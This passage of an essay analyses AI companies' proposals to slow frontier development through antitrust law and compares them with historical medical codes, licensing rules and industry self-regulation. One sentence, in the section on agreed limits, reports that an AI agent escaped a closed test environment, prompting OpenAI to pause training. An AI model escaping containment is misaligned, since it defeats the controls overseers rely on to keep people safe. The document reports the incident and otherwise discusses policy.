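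If the delay was real, Anthropic gave up some of its position and got no cartel profit in return. It may have gained in reputation, but a small benefit does not prove a bad motive. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that using such a public statement as cover would be risky, because someone inside would probably expose it. An outsider would need to see the training schedule as it stood before the decision to settle this.

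Amodei also described a way for restraint to spread without any agreement. Many people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This raises no antitrust problem, since the companies are competing for staff. The method suits practices that attract good engineers, such as publishing safety research. It seems less likely to persuade a company to give up its lead, and Amodei accepts that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

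### Limits agreed among rivals

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies are not left behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause came at "a real competitive cost".

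The engineers made almost exactly this argument to the Supreme Court when they said that competition puts careful people at a disadvantage, so they need a common rule. In the worked example, the argument would be right whenever h is above 20, because only an agreement lowers the total. But the proposal is too vague for anyone to estimate its effect on prices or safety. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

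They did suggest a measure. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Researchers also express it as "loss".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own record of pretraining loss over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system for pacing AI would need to reduce them. He also pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns tasks such as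 writing code and solving science problems. A company could therefore stop just short of the limit in pretraining and then make the model far more capable through reinforcement learning.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel lasts only if its members can detect cheating. Firms that cannot compete on price also tend to compete on something else. A doctor bound by Percival's common fee could still attract patients by visiting them more often for the same money. AI companies that agreed to limit only perplexity could likewise compete in other ways, whether they wanted to protect the public or their profits.

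Kaplan and Constantin also describe the OpenAI proposals a little differently, and the difference might matter a good deal to a court. In Kaplan's account of Pachocki's article, each company could adopt the common limits individually, while Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman want the companies to agree on them.

### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides alone to build more slowly has made no agreement, so this part of the law does not apply to Anthropic's six-week delay. Nor does it apply to rivals that act alike if each decided for itself. But courts can infer an agreement from behaviour. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and asking them to impose restrictions on rival cinemas. The distributors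 complied, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough to establish a conspiracy, even without direct proof that they had spoken to one another. AI companies could face a similar argument if they individually adopted a limit that one of them had publicly proposed to all the others.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the first of his essays on pacing, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers object to an agreement among the chief rivals, which they say makes paid subscriptions less valuable, but not to a company slowing down on its own. Their complaint relies on the companies'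 own public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Praising a rival's essay on the day it appears is fairly weak evidence of a binding deal, and the plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies slowed down because of the deal.

The plaintiffs are suing over what the worked example counts as the buyers' loss of 2,400. Their lead lawyer warns that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements control its safety, but the injury they allege is to subscribers. The companies would presumably like to answer that h is large, but after the engineers' case, a court may refuse to consider that defense, however good the evidence for it.

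Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before it began. The companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the Trump administration suspected them of trying to shut out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest ways to organise safety talks in the meantime.

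A narrow waiver would let engineers from two companies compare methods for catching a misbehaving model, without restricting what either company sells. A broad exemption would also cover a joint decision to postpone new models, which does restrict what they sell. The worked example gives a reason to permit that decision if the danger is great enough, but no reason to let the companies judge the danger themselves, since they collect 1,600 whether the danger is great or small.

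Most specialists seem to want something short of an exemption. In 2021, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield pointed out that several kinds of cooperation on AI safety might conflict with competition law, and they looked for ways to reduce the risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes a panel of unnamed antitrust experts on the question of an agreed slowdown. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would be useful. Companies can, for example, describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. One expert thought that regulators should not weigh lost competition against safety, and that the engineers' case arguably forbids it. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel, but the answers are not especially favorable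 to business. One of the experts wrote that the major developers had already proved their incentives were wrong and that the government should regulate them in advance.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. This is probably true of sharing research or setting technical standards. It is harder to see how existing law would allow an agreement whose purpose is to delay better products.

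Another expert on the Chamber's panel warned of industries that had set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In 1969 the US Department of Justice accused the big American car makers of using a joint research programme on exhaust fumes to avoid competing over pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the charge. If the accusation was right, they had agreed to slow the development of technology that would have reduced harm to third parties. An AI pact that slowed all research equally could likewise hold back safety work such as monitoring and alignment.

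The companies can avoid the problem by asking for a law. American courts generally protect competitors who lobby together, even for rules that would limit competition, and the plaintiffs in California say they don't object to such lobbying. Amodei's November essay outlines a bill that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and pace frontier development. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the bill (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted only the cartel's profit would have little reason to ask for this, because liability would make it pay for part of the harm it causes. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it is not enough on its own, because a large enough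 disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

### How a delay differs from a smaller quantity

In the worked example, the cartel keeps selling 40 units instead of 80. A company that delays a model still intends to sell it, so the delay postpones both the sales and the harm. The public gains from the delay if somebody uses the time to make the model safer, but the example leaves this out because it holds h constant.

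If the figures are yearly and h is 30, competition yields a total gain of 800 a year, so society loses 800 once if every firm waits a year before selling anything. If safety work during that year lowers h to 25, each later year yields 1,200, and the extra 400 a year makes up the loss after two years of sales. If nobody does the work, h is still 30 and the 800 is lost for no benefit. Waiting is worthwhile in itself only when h is above 40, because the product then does more harm than good.

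The firms' profit changes too, since a firm that sells nothing for a year does not earn 1,600. AI companies, however, would keep selling their existing models during an agreed delay, and each could postpone the expense of training the next one without fear that a rival would overtake it. Investigators who suspected a cartel would do well to check whether the companies cut their spending on computing power or raised the prices of models already on sale.

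The example also counts harm per unit sold, which suits exhaust fumes better than AI. A thousand extra subscriptions to a harmless model add little danger, but one copy of a model that can improve itself without human control might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Halving sales would then protect hardly anyone, whereas a limit on capability might protect a great many people without affecting sales of today's models.

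The delay a restriction causes can also differ from the restriction's length. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors, and he committed Anthropic to a 14-day trial version. Gould and Bostock (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of a 60-day and a 14-day wait. In the model, artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrived 126 days later with the 60-day wait and 37 days later with the 14-day wait. The delays are longer than the waits, presumably because the wait recurs with each new model. The 60-day wait still causes a delay of only about four months, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's own estimates for the 14-day version are somewhat lower, at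 about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

These figures come from one family of models, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. They suggest that a two-week wait, repeated throughout, would slow dangerous capabilities more than a single six-week delay in pretraining. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is closer to the fixed quantity in the example, but because it would save the companies money, it would need closer monitoring for cartel profits than a waiting period would.

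Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals would gain less time than that, and Lifland thinks that many years are necessary. With so little time, much depends on how the companies use it. Amodei said the six weeks were mainly for improving the security of the model's weights and its alignment. The public benefits from the delay mostly to the extent that Anthropic makes these improvements before it starts training in January.

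## Rules about who may practise or build

Entry rules decide who can join a trade, while agreements on fees or output bind people already in it. An entry rule can raise prices just as effectively as such an agreement, because patients with fewer doctors to choose from usually pay more. It can also keep dangerous people out. Many entry rules do both, so it is hard to say whether the guild charge against them is fair.

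### Percival's three orders

Percival wanted doctors in large and wealthy towns to keep physic, the physician's work, separate from surgery. He argued that each subject was too big for one person to practise both well, and that dividing labour helps the professions as much as it helps manufacturing. He also said that no physician or surgeon should use more than one title. In the chapter on apothecaries, he added that only a physician should stand in for an absent physician, and only a surgeon for a surgeon.

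Specialisation probably helped patients, since a surgeon who operates every week is likely to be better at it than a physician who operates twice a year. That is a reason to let doctors specialise, but not to make someone who had learned both medicine and surgery choose between them. The physicians, who charged the most, also had the most to lose if surgeons and apothecaries took over prescribing.

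Percival showed some tolerance of outsiders. He told doctors to discourage quack medicines, which he called disgraceful to the profession, harmful and often fatal. But if a patient insisted on one, the doctor was to explain that it would probably fail, keep attending him, and limit the damage. Percival also let able practitioners without a degree join consultations, because he regarded a university education as only "presumptive evidence" of ability.

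### The consultation clause

The American Medical Association nearly reversed that last rule in 1847. Under its code, a regular medical education ought to be "the only acknowledged right" to practise. The code replaced Percival's able outsider with a "regular practitioner" licensed by a board that the AMA recognised. Its consultation clause ruled out consulting with anyone whose practice rested on "an exclusive dogma" and who rejected the profession's accumulated experience and the findings of sciences such as anatomy and physiology.

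The clause named no sect, and it sounds reasonable, since a practitioner who thinks one principle explains every disease will probably give a poor second opinion. But the AMA also told patients that their first duty was to choose a regularly educated doctor and that they should never send for a consultant without that doctor's consent. A patient who wanted a second opinion from outside regular medicine therefore had to change doctors to get it.

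The main targets were homeopaths, who followed the German physician Samuel Hahnemann. They believed that a substance that causes symptoms in a healthy person can cure similar symptoms in a sick one, and they diluted their remedies until little or nothing of the substance remained. Many had ordinary medical degrees. In *The Status of the Medical Profession in the State of New York* (1883), Piffard, a New York physician who disliked the AMA's code, described how the attempt to exclude them had gone wrong. The AMA's founders had expected patients to fear trusting a serious case to a homeopath if no other doctor would consult with him. But regular doctors of the 1840s relied on bleeding, purging and blistering, while homeopathic remedies were pleasant to take. People tried them for minor illnesses, recovered, and went back with worse ones. Piffard thought that regular treatment often did more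 harm than good, which would mean that the profession was insisting on the more dangerous option for some patients.

Enforcement could be absurd. Soon after an 1866 New York law gave county societies more power to expel members, the Westchester society expelled a doctor for buying sugar pills by the pound from a homeopathic pharmacy. He had used them to persuade children to take his medicines. The state society upheld the expulsion, and he could then find colleagues only among homeopaths. As far as Piffard knew, no homeopathic society had ever expelled a member for prescribing quinine.

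An earlier exclusion had backfired even more badly. In about 1842 the Orange County society stopped a doctor with homeopathic leanings from practising there. His friends went to the legislature, which in 1844 took this power away from the societies and let virtually anyone practise medicine in the state. The law stayed that way for thirty years. The episode shows how a profession can lose a useful power by abusing it, though Piffard probably blamed the societies for too much. He was defending a rival code, and many other states also repealed their licensing laws in those decades.

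Nathan Smith Davis, a physician who had led the campaign to found the AMA, made the consultation clause even stricter. According to *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, Mohr's review of Baker's history of American medical ethics, Baker reads the original clause as an inclusive compromise meant to promote good practice. In the last quarter of the nineteenth century, Davis and his allies treated it as an absolute rule and used it to punish even the best-educated homeopaths. Piffard's account suggests that the founders had wanted to exclude homeopaths from the start, so Baker may judge the original clause too favourably and Davis too harshly.

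Davis was much less strict on race, letting state and local societies decide whether to recognise Black physicians, a question that would have caused trouble nationally. In 1870 the AMA's annual meeting refused to seat delegates from the National Medical Society in Washington, which had Black and white members, but seated those from the city's all-white society. Many local societies excluded Black doctors for generations, and in 1895 Black physicians founded their own national association. The AMA apologised in 2008.

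The exclusion of Black doctors is some of the most damaging evidence against the AMA. A Black doctor who had a good degree and did not base his practice on an exclusive dogma met every requirement in the consultation clause, and keeping him out could not protect any patient. The AMA had a national rule against consulting with homeopaths but none against rejecting a colleague for his race.

New York's state society rebelled in 1882 by allowing its members to consult with any legally qualified practitioner. The AMA refused to seat its delegates, and the society split. In 1903 the AMA replaced its code with a set of advisory principles. Doctors with homeopathic training could now join as long as they did not describe their practice as sectarian, and many did. Mohr reports that Baker thinks the profession gave up too much along with the clause, because most physicians then preferred to have no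 ethical guidance from above.

### Chiropractors in court

The AMA later enforced a similar ban against chiropractors, who treat patients mainly by manipulating the spine. In 1963 it set up a Committee on Quackery to contain and eventually eliminate chiropractic. The AMA's ethical principles barred doctors from associating professionally with anyone who practised an unscientific method, and in 1966 the association declared chiropractic an "unscientific cult". It dropped the restriction in 1980, four years after Chester Wilk and other chiropractors sued it under antitrust law.

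A jury sided with the AMA, but an appeals court ordered a new trial and set out a defence based on patient care. To use this defence, the AMA had to show that it was sincerely concerned about scientific method in the care of patients, that this concern was objectively reasonable, that it was the main motive for the boycott, and that no measure less harmful to competition would have been adequate. In 1987 Judge Susan Getzendanner accepted that the AMA was sincere and that concern for patients was its main motive. She still ruled against it because it had not shown that its concern was reasonable throughout the boycott, or that a milder measure, such as a public information campaign, would have been inadequate. The appeals court upheld her decision in 1990.

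The society of engineers that banned competitive bidding never got to make this kind of defence. The last condition in *Wilk* is especially useful for judging rules on entry, because a sincere profession can easily fail to ask whether a warning would work as well as a ban.

### Why a profession sets the standard too high

Patients often cannot tell a good doctor from a bad one, even after treatment, because many illnesses clear up on their own. In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland analysed how this affects a market and when a minimum standard helps. He built on George Akerlof's analysis of used cars, in which sellers know which cars are "lemons" and buyers do not.

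Suppose a town has 100 people who could practise medicine, with skill spread evenly from 0 to 100. In another job, each could earn an amount equal to his medical skill, so the best doctors need the highest fee to practise. Patients know only the average skill of practising doctors. Each doctor treats one patient, and the last patient will pay 50, plus twice the average skill, minus the number of patients treated.

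With no standard, the fee settles at 50. Everyone with skill below 50 practises, so average skill is 25, and the formula gives a fee of 50 + 50 − 50 = 50. The better half of the doctors take other jobs, because patients cannot recognise them and will not pay them more.

Now the town bans anyone with skill below 25. Average skill rises, patients are willing to pay more, and the higher fee draws the better doctors back until all of them are practising. The fee settles at 100, and the town has 75 doctors instead of 50, so the ban has increased both the number of doctors and their average skill.

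If the licensed doctors set the standard themselves to maximise their combined gain, they choose a standard of 50. The best doctors are already practising when the standard is 25, so raising it to 50 only removes the least skilled. Average skill still goes up, but the number of doctors falls back to 50 and the fee rises to 150.

| Minimum skill | Doctors | Average skill | Fee | Patients' gain | Doctors' gain | Total gain |
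|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| 25 | 75 | 62.5 | 100 | 2,812.5 | 2,812.5 | 5,625 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 150 | 1,250 | 3,750 | 5,000 |

The doctors' gain is what they earn above what they could earn in other jobs. When doctors set the standard, patients see much better doctors than they would with no standard, but they are no better off because higher fees and fewer appointments cancel the whole benefit. The profession can truthfully say that it has raised quality, but it sets the standard too high because, like a cartel that sells too little, it doesn't count what its customers lose.

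Leland's result depends on his assumptions. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, but found that several of Leland's conclusions fail if better practitioners have less to gain from other work. The blog Healthcare Economist notes that licensing helps most where buyers care a lot about quality and quality is cheap to provide. The second condition probably does not hold in medicine. Leland accepted that certification would often be better. Certification lets patients see who has passed the test and leaves them free to choose someone who has not.

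Professions also argue that bad rivals damage everyone's reputation. Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, modelled two groups of producers that customers can tell apart. If the groups' costs of providing high quality are unrelated, and each group has its own inspector, poor work by one does not affect what customers believe about the other. This weakens the reputational argument for the consultation clause, since patients knew whether they were seeing a homeopath.

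### Evidence from midwives, lawyers and others

The best evidence that entry rules can save lives comes from the licensing of American midwives. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied the years from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states began to require midwives to have a licence. Early in that period, most births took place at home under one doctor or midwife, so the effect of a licence is easier to identify than in a modern hospital. They compared the change in each state's death rate after its law with the trend in other states, and found that licensing reduced deaths from pregnancy and childbirth by 7 to 8 per cent. If midwives attended 40 per cent of births and only their patients benefited, deaths in that group fell by about 18 per cent.

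General improvements in hygiene could have produced the same pattern, but they should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, and those deaths did not fall with the midwifery laws. The laws' effect was also larger where midwives had to graduate from a recognised school, and in cities, where enforcement seems to have been stricter.

These laws saved some of the midwives' patients, but they also worked much like guild rules, and doctors who wanted to get rid of midwives as competitors helped to bring them in. Doctors blamed midwives for puerperal fever, an infection that caused about half of maternal deaths, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies at the time found that mothers died more often under doctors than under trained midwives. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence. New York, Maryland and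 West Virginia forbade licensed midwives even to perform vaginal examinations, and Mississippi judged applicants partly on their reputation for calling a doctor to difficult cases.

Licensing did not clearly reduce the number of trained midwives. Anderson and colleagues estimate that it added about 12 midwives per 100,000 women of childbearing age, compared with an average of 74, but the estimate is so imprecise that there may have been no change. They had no count of the untrained women who attended births, so it remains possible that some mothers lost the only help they could afford.

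Making existing requirements stricter seems to achieve much less. In one study that Anderson and colleagues review, Air Force recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental care cost more in those states. Cox and Foster, who reviewed the research for the Federal Trade Commission, also found that licensing frequently raises prices and that many restrictions do not appear to improve quality. The midwives went from no rules to some, and that first step may be the one that helps, as in the example, where a standard of 25 helps patients and a standard of 50 does not.

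In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2022), Kleiner and Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others do not, such as electricians and dental assistants. Going from no licensing to full licensing raised wages by 15 per cent and cut employment by 29 per cent. Customers valued the work more, but this made up for only 80 per cent of the higher price. Overall, licensing reduced the value of the trade by about 12 per cent. Workers bore most of that loss, because higher wages did not fully repay the required training. The guild charge can still hold, because states often exempt people already in the occupation, so newcomers pay for the training while established members enjoy the higher wages.

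These results are weak evidence about doctors, whom every state licenses. When Kleiner and Soltas extrapolated to universally licensed occupations, they found that licensing probably does more good than harm.

The evidence on lawyers is mixed. Pagliero (2011), in *What is the objective of professional licensing?*, tested whether licensing for new American lawyers fits the aim of protecting clients or of raising salaries by restricting supply, and his results support the second. But *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Mobility* (2024) found that when states let experienced lawyers from elsewhere skip the bar exam, 38 per cent more of them obtained a new licence, and the additional lawyers got into more disciplinary trouble. Both findings can be true, because an exam can keep out some bad lawyers and still be harder than clients need it to be.

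### Licences for AI developers

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models later that month. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. By October, the researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun were accusing large AI companies of exaggerating the danger to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its models' weights, so he also had an interest in the outcome.

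Leland's argument for a minimum standard applies only partly to AI models, because a business can try a model on its own work before paying for it and switch if the results are poor. The main reason to license AI developers is harm to third parties. Kleiner and Soltas leave this harm out of their calculation, although they mention passers-by at a building site as a possible reason to license construction workers. Certification would not protect third parties, because a customer could knowingly choose an uncertified model that then harmed a stranger. The case for licensing is therefore stronger for developers of very dangerous models than for most occupations.

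AI companies would still have reason to ask for the wrong standard. A large company gains from any requirement that costs its rivals more than it costs itself, whether or not it makes anyone safer. It can easily accept a rule that requires a big compliance department, but not one that might block its own next model. If the leading companies wrote the requirements, they might require too much paperwork and set too few real limits.

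### Thresholds and small companies

Legislators have mostly set thresholds for regulation rather than required licences. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before training a model.

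A threshold this high does protect small firms. On Nvidia's H100 chips, running at about 40 per cent of their top speed, 10²⁶ operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that can spend that much on one model can afford to write a safety report. As chips improve, the cost will fall and the rule will cover smaller companies, though California's revenue test would still exempt them from the heaviest duties.

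But computing power is a poor measure of danger. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, one of the best open models of its time. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training took six times the product of these two numbers, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Any threshold high enough to exempt small developers will probably miss some capable models.

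Anthropic endorsed the California bill in September 2025. The next month David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of damaging start-ups and of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture (bending regulation to its own advantage). Dario Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the law exempted companies below $500 million in revenue. This is a good answer to the charge about start-ups. Anthropic could still have hoped for an advantage over rivals of its own size, but only a small one, because the law mostly required things that they had also promised to do.

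The capability limits that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 would go further, because a company could not exceed a limit without adequate safeguards. If a government body judged the safeguards, the limits would in effect be a licensing system. If the companies judged them, the leading companies would decide when a newcomer may catch up. New York's county medical societies had a similar power over newcomers before 1844, and the Orange County society used it to keep out a doctor whose ideas it disliked.

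### Open weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so a law that required developers to be able to withdraw a model would in effect ban open weights without mentioning them, much as the AMA's clause excluded homeopaths without mentioning them. An early version of a 2024 California bill worried open-model developers because it required them to be able to shut a model down. Its sponsor narrowed the duty to copies that the developer still controlled, but the governor vetoed the bill. The European Union excuses open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a firm that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, which helps small firms.

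Companies that publish weights disagree about regulation. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it said went far beyond the AI Act. Mistral, a French company known for its open models, signed it, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it made open. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which also publishes models, had complained in June that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied saying anything like that. In September 2026 Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which leaves companies free to publish weights.

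OpenAI has both sought restrictions on a direct competitor's open models and released open models of its own. In March 2025 it urged the US government to restrict models made in China, and named DeepSeek, whose open models were pushing down the price of AI. Security worries about Chinese software may well be justified, but OpenAI was asking the state to keep out a cheaper rival. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it stayed below the "high" level in the company's framework.

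That kind of test meets the last condition in *Wilk* better than a ban does, because it stops only the models that turn out to be dangerous. But it is expensive, and a university group might not be able to afford it. Some American midwives faced a similar problem, and in many states they could get a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. From 1921 the federal government helped to pay for their training. A public laboratory that tested open models for free could likewise keep a safety requirement from excluding developers who can't afford the test.

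## Using a code to win trust and forestall legislation

A public laboratory that tests a model provides an outside check on the company's work. Such checks cost money, and people who already trust the company may see no reason to pay for them. A company or profession that publishes a code can therefore escape some outside checks, either because its customers stop looking for faults or because legislators decide a law is not worth the trouble.

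### Trust and second opinions

The sociologists whom Waddington criticised argued that professions have codes because clients cannot judge professional work, as Alexander Carr-Saunders and Paul Wilson had argued in 1933. T. H. Marshall added in 1939 that codes rest on a belief that clients have to trust professionals in a way that buyers do not have to trust sellers. A patient with a fever, for example, cannot inspect the treatment as a buyer can inspect the joints of a table.

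Waddington also describes an older check on doctors, which was patronage by the richest patients in the eighteenth century. A patron decided what he needed and how the doctor should provide it, and a doctor who depended on him had little reason to side with other doctors. As the market for medicine widened in the nineteenth century, patronage broke down and doctors began to regulate one another. Waddington calls this change a precondition for codes, not their cause. Still, doctors were taking over a job that some clients had done for themselves.

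Berlant's idea of trust inducement, from *Medical Ethics and Professional Monopoly* (1978), reverses the sociologists' explanation, because a patient who trusts the profession has less reason to compare doctors, ask for a second opinion or complain. The AMA was fairly open about wanting this. In its 1847 code, it told patients never to let their own "crude opinions" about a prescription affect whether they followed it.

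Suppose bad treatment costs a patient 40, and a second opinion, which always catches it, costs 2. The second opinion is worth buying if the chance of bad treatment is above 5 per cent, since 5 per cent of 40 is 2. A patient who thinks the chance is 8 per cent buys one. Then the profession publishes a code, and he stops buying second opinions because he now thinks the chance is 4 per cent. If the code has halved the amount of bad treatment, he is better off, because his expected loss of 1.6 is less than the 2 he used to pay. If doctors behave as they did before, his expected loss is 3.2, and doctors have less reason to improve when nobody checks their work.

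Carr-Saunders and Wilson assumed that codes improve conduct, while Berlant suspected that codes mainly help the profession keep its monopoly. Patients who no longer check their doctors' conduct cannot easily tell which view is right.

### Doing just enough to prevent a law

A business can test an AI model before buying it, so trust matters less in that sale than in medicine. But people outside the sale whom the model might harm usually cannot test it, and they depend on legislators to check it for them. Economists have studied how companies can persuade the public not to demand a law.

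*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can forestall pollution laws. Companies first decide how much to cut their pollution. Members of the public then decide whether to pay for a political campaign, including the cost of getting organised. If they do, legislators set a rule under pressure from both sides. Because companies can foresee this, they may cut pollution just enough that a campaign isn't worth its cost.

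Suppose a law would be worth 8 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 3. If the companies do nothing, the public campaigns and nets 5. If the companies adopt a voluntary measure worth 5.1, a campaign could add only 2.9 at a cost of 3, so nobody campaigns. The public is slightly better off than if it had campaigned, though the measure is worth less to it than the law would have been. The companies gain too if the measure costs them less than the law. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which such self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once the cost of influencing policy is included.

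The companies' best offer falls as the cost of the campaign rises. If the campaign costs 1, they must offer more than 7. If it costs 6, slightly more than 2 is enough, and if it costs 8, they need not offer anything. They can also offer less when the campaign might fail. If a campaign costs 3 and has an even chance of success, a measure worth slightly more than 2 will prevent it. Companies that want to do less therefore have a reason to make campaigning more expensive or less likely to succeed.

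The result depends above all on the companies carrying out the voluntary measure. If the public believes the measure is worth 5.1 but the companies deliver only 2, the public gets 2 when it could have had 5. It can campaign once it discovers this, but by then it has lost time and may have suffered harm that a law would have prevented. The patients in Berlant's account had the same problem, since they could not see whether doctors kept to the code.

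The example also assumes that the people who would benefit from a law can share the cost of campaigning for it. The possible victims of an AI accident are scattered and mostly don't know who they are, so each may leave the work to others. The example also holds the law's value fixed. If models become more dangerous and the law is worth 14 next year, campaigning against companies that still offer 5.1 would bring a net gain of 5.9. The companies would then have to improve their code or expect a law.

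Some evidence supports the model. Maxwell and colleagues found that American companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where membership of conservation groups had grown, which they took as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. If people react to AI in the same way, a joint accord should do more to prevent a law than one company's safety framework.

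Companies can have other reasons for restraint. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, called the sudden spread of voluntary environmental protection strange, "if not downright suspicious", but he also listed more innocent explanations, such as that cutting pollution can reduce waste and save money. An AI company that tests its models more carefully may also avoid an expensive failure. The public benefits from the testing whatever the motive, but a company that tested only to prevent a law will probably stop once the threat of that law goes away.

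### Ethics washing

Critics of technology companies made a similar argument in the late 2010s under the name "ethics washing", by analogy with "greenwashing". Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, wrote that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'", an easy option for policymakers who could not or would not pass laws. His example was a conference panel on which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the fact that DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

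In April 2019, Times Higher Education reported, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger told university leaders that companies were cultivating ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. He had just spent nine months in a group of 52 experts who wrote ethics guidelines on AI for the European Commission. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, he and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining uses of AI that Europe should never permit. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The final guidelines discussed such uses as "critical concerns" and dropped the phrase "red lines". In an opinion piece that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on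 the subject.

Metzinger knew how the guidelines had come about, so his account of the lobbying deserves weight. But the guidelines did not prevent a law. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and the version the European Union adopted in 2024 bans some kinds of social scoring, though it exempts military uses of AI. The guidelines may have delayed the law, or they may have helped legislators write it, but we cannot know what would have happened without them.

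Wagner did not want to abandon ethics, and he proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously:

- The authors involve the people affected early and regularly.
- Someone independent oversees the commitment, though not necessarily in public.
- The authors explain how and why they reach decisions.
- They keep a stable list of standards and can justify choosing those standards over others.
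- They do not use ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights.
- They state how the commitment relates to the law, and what happens if the two conflict.

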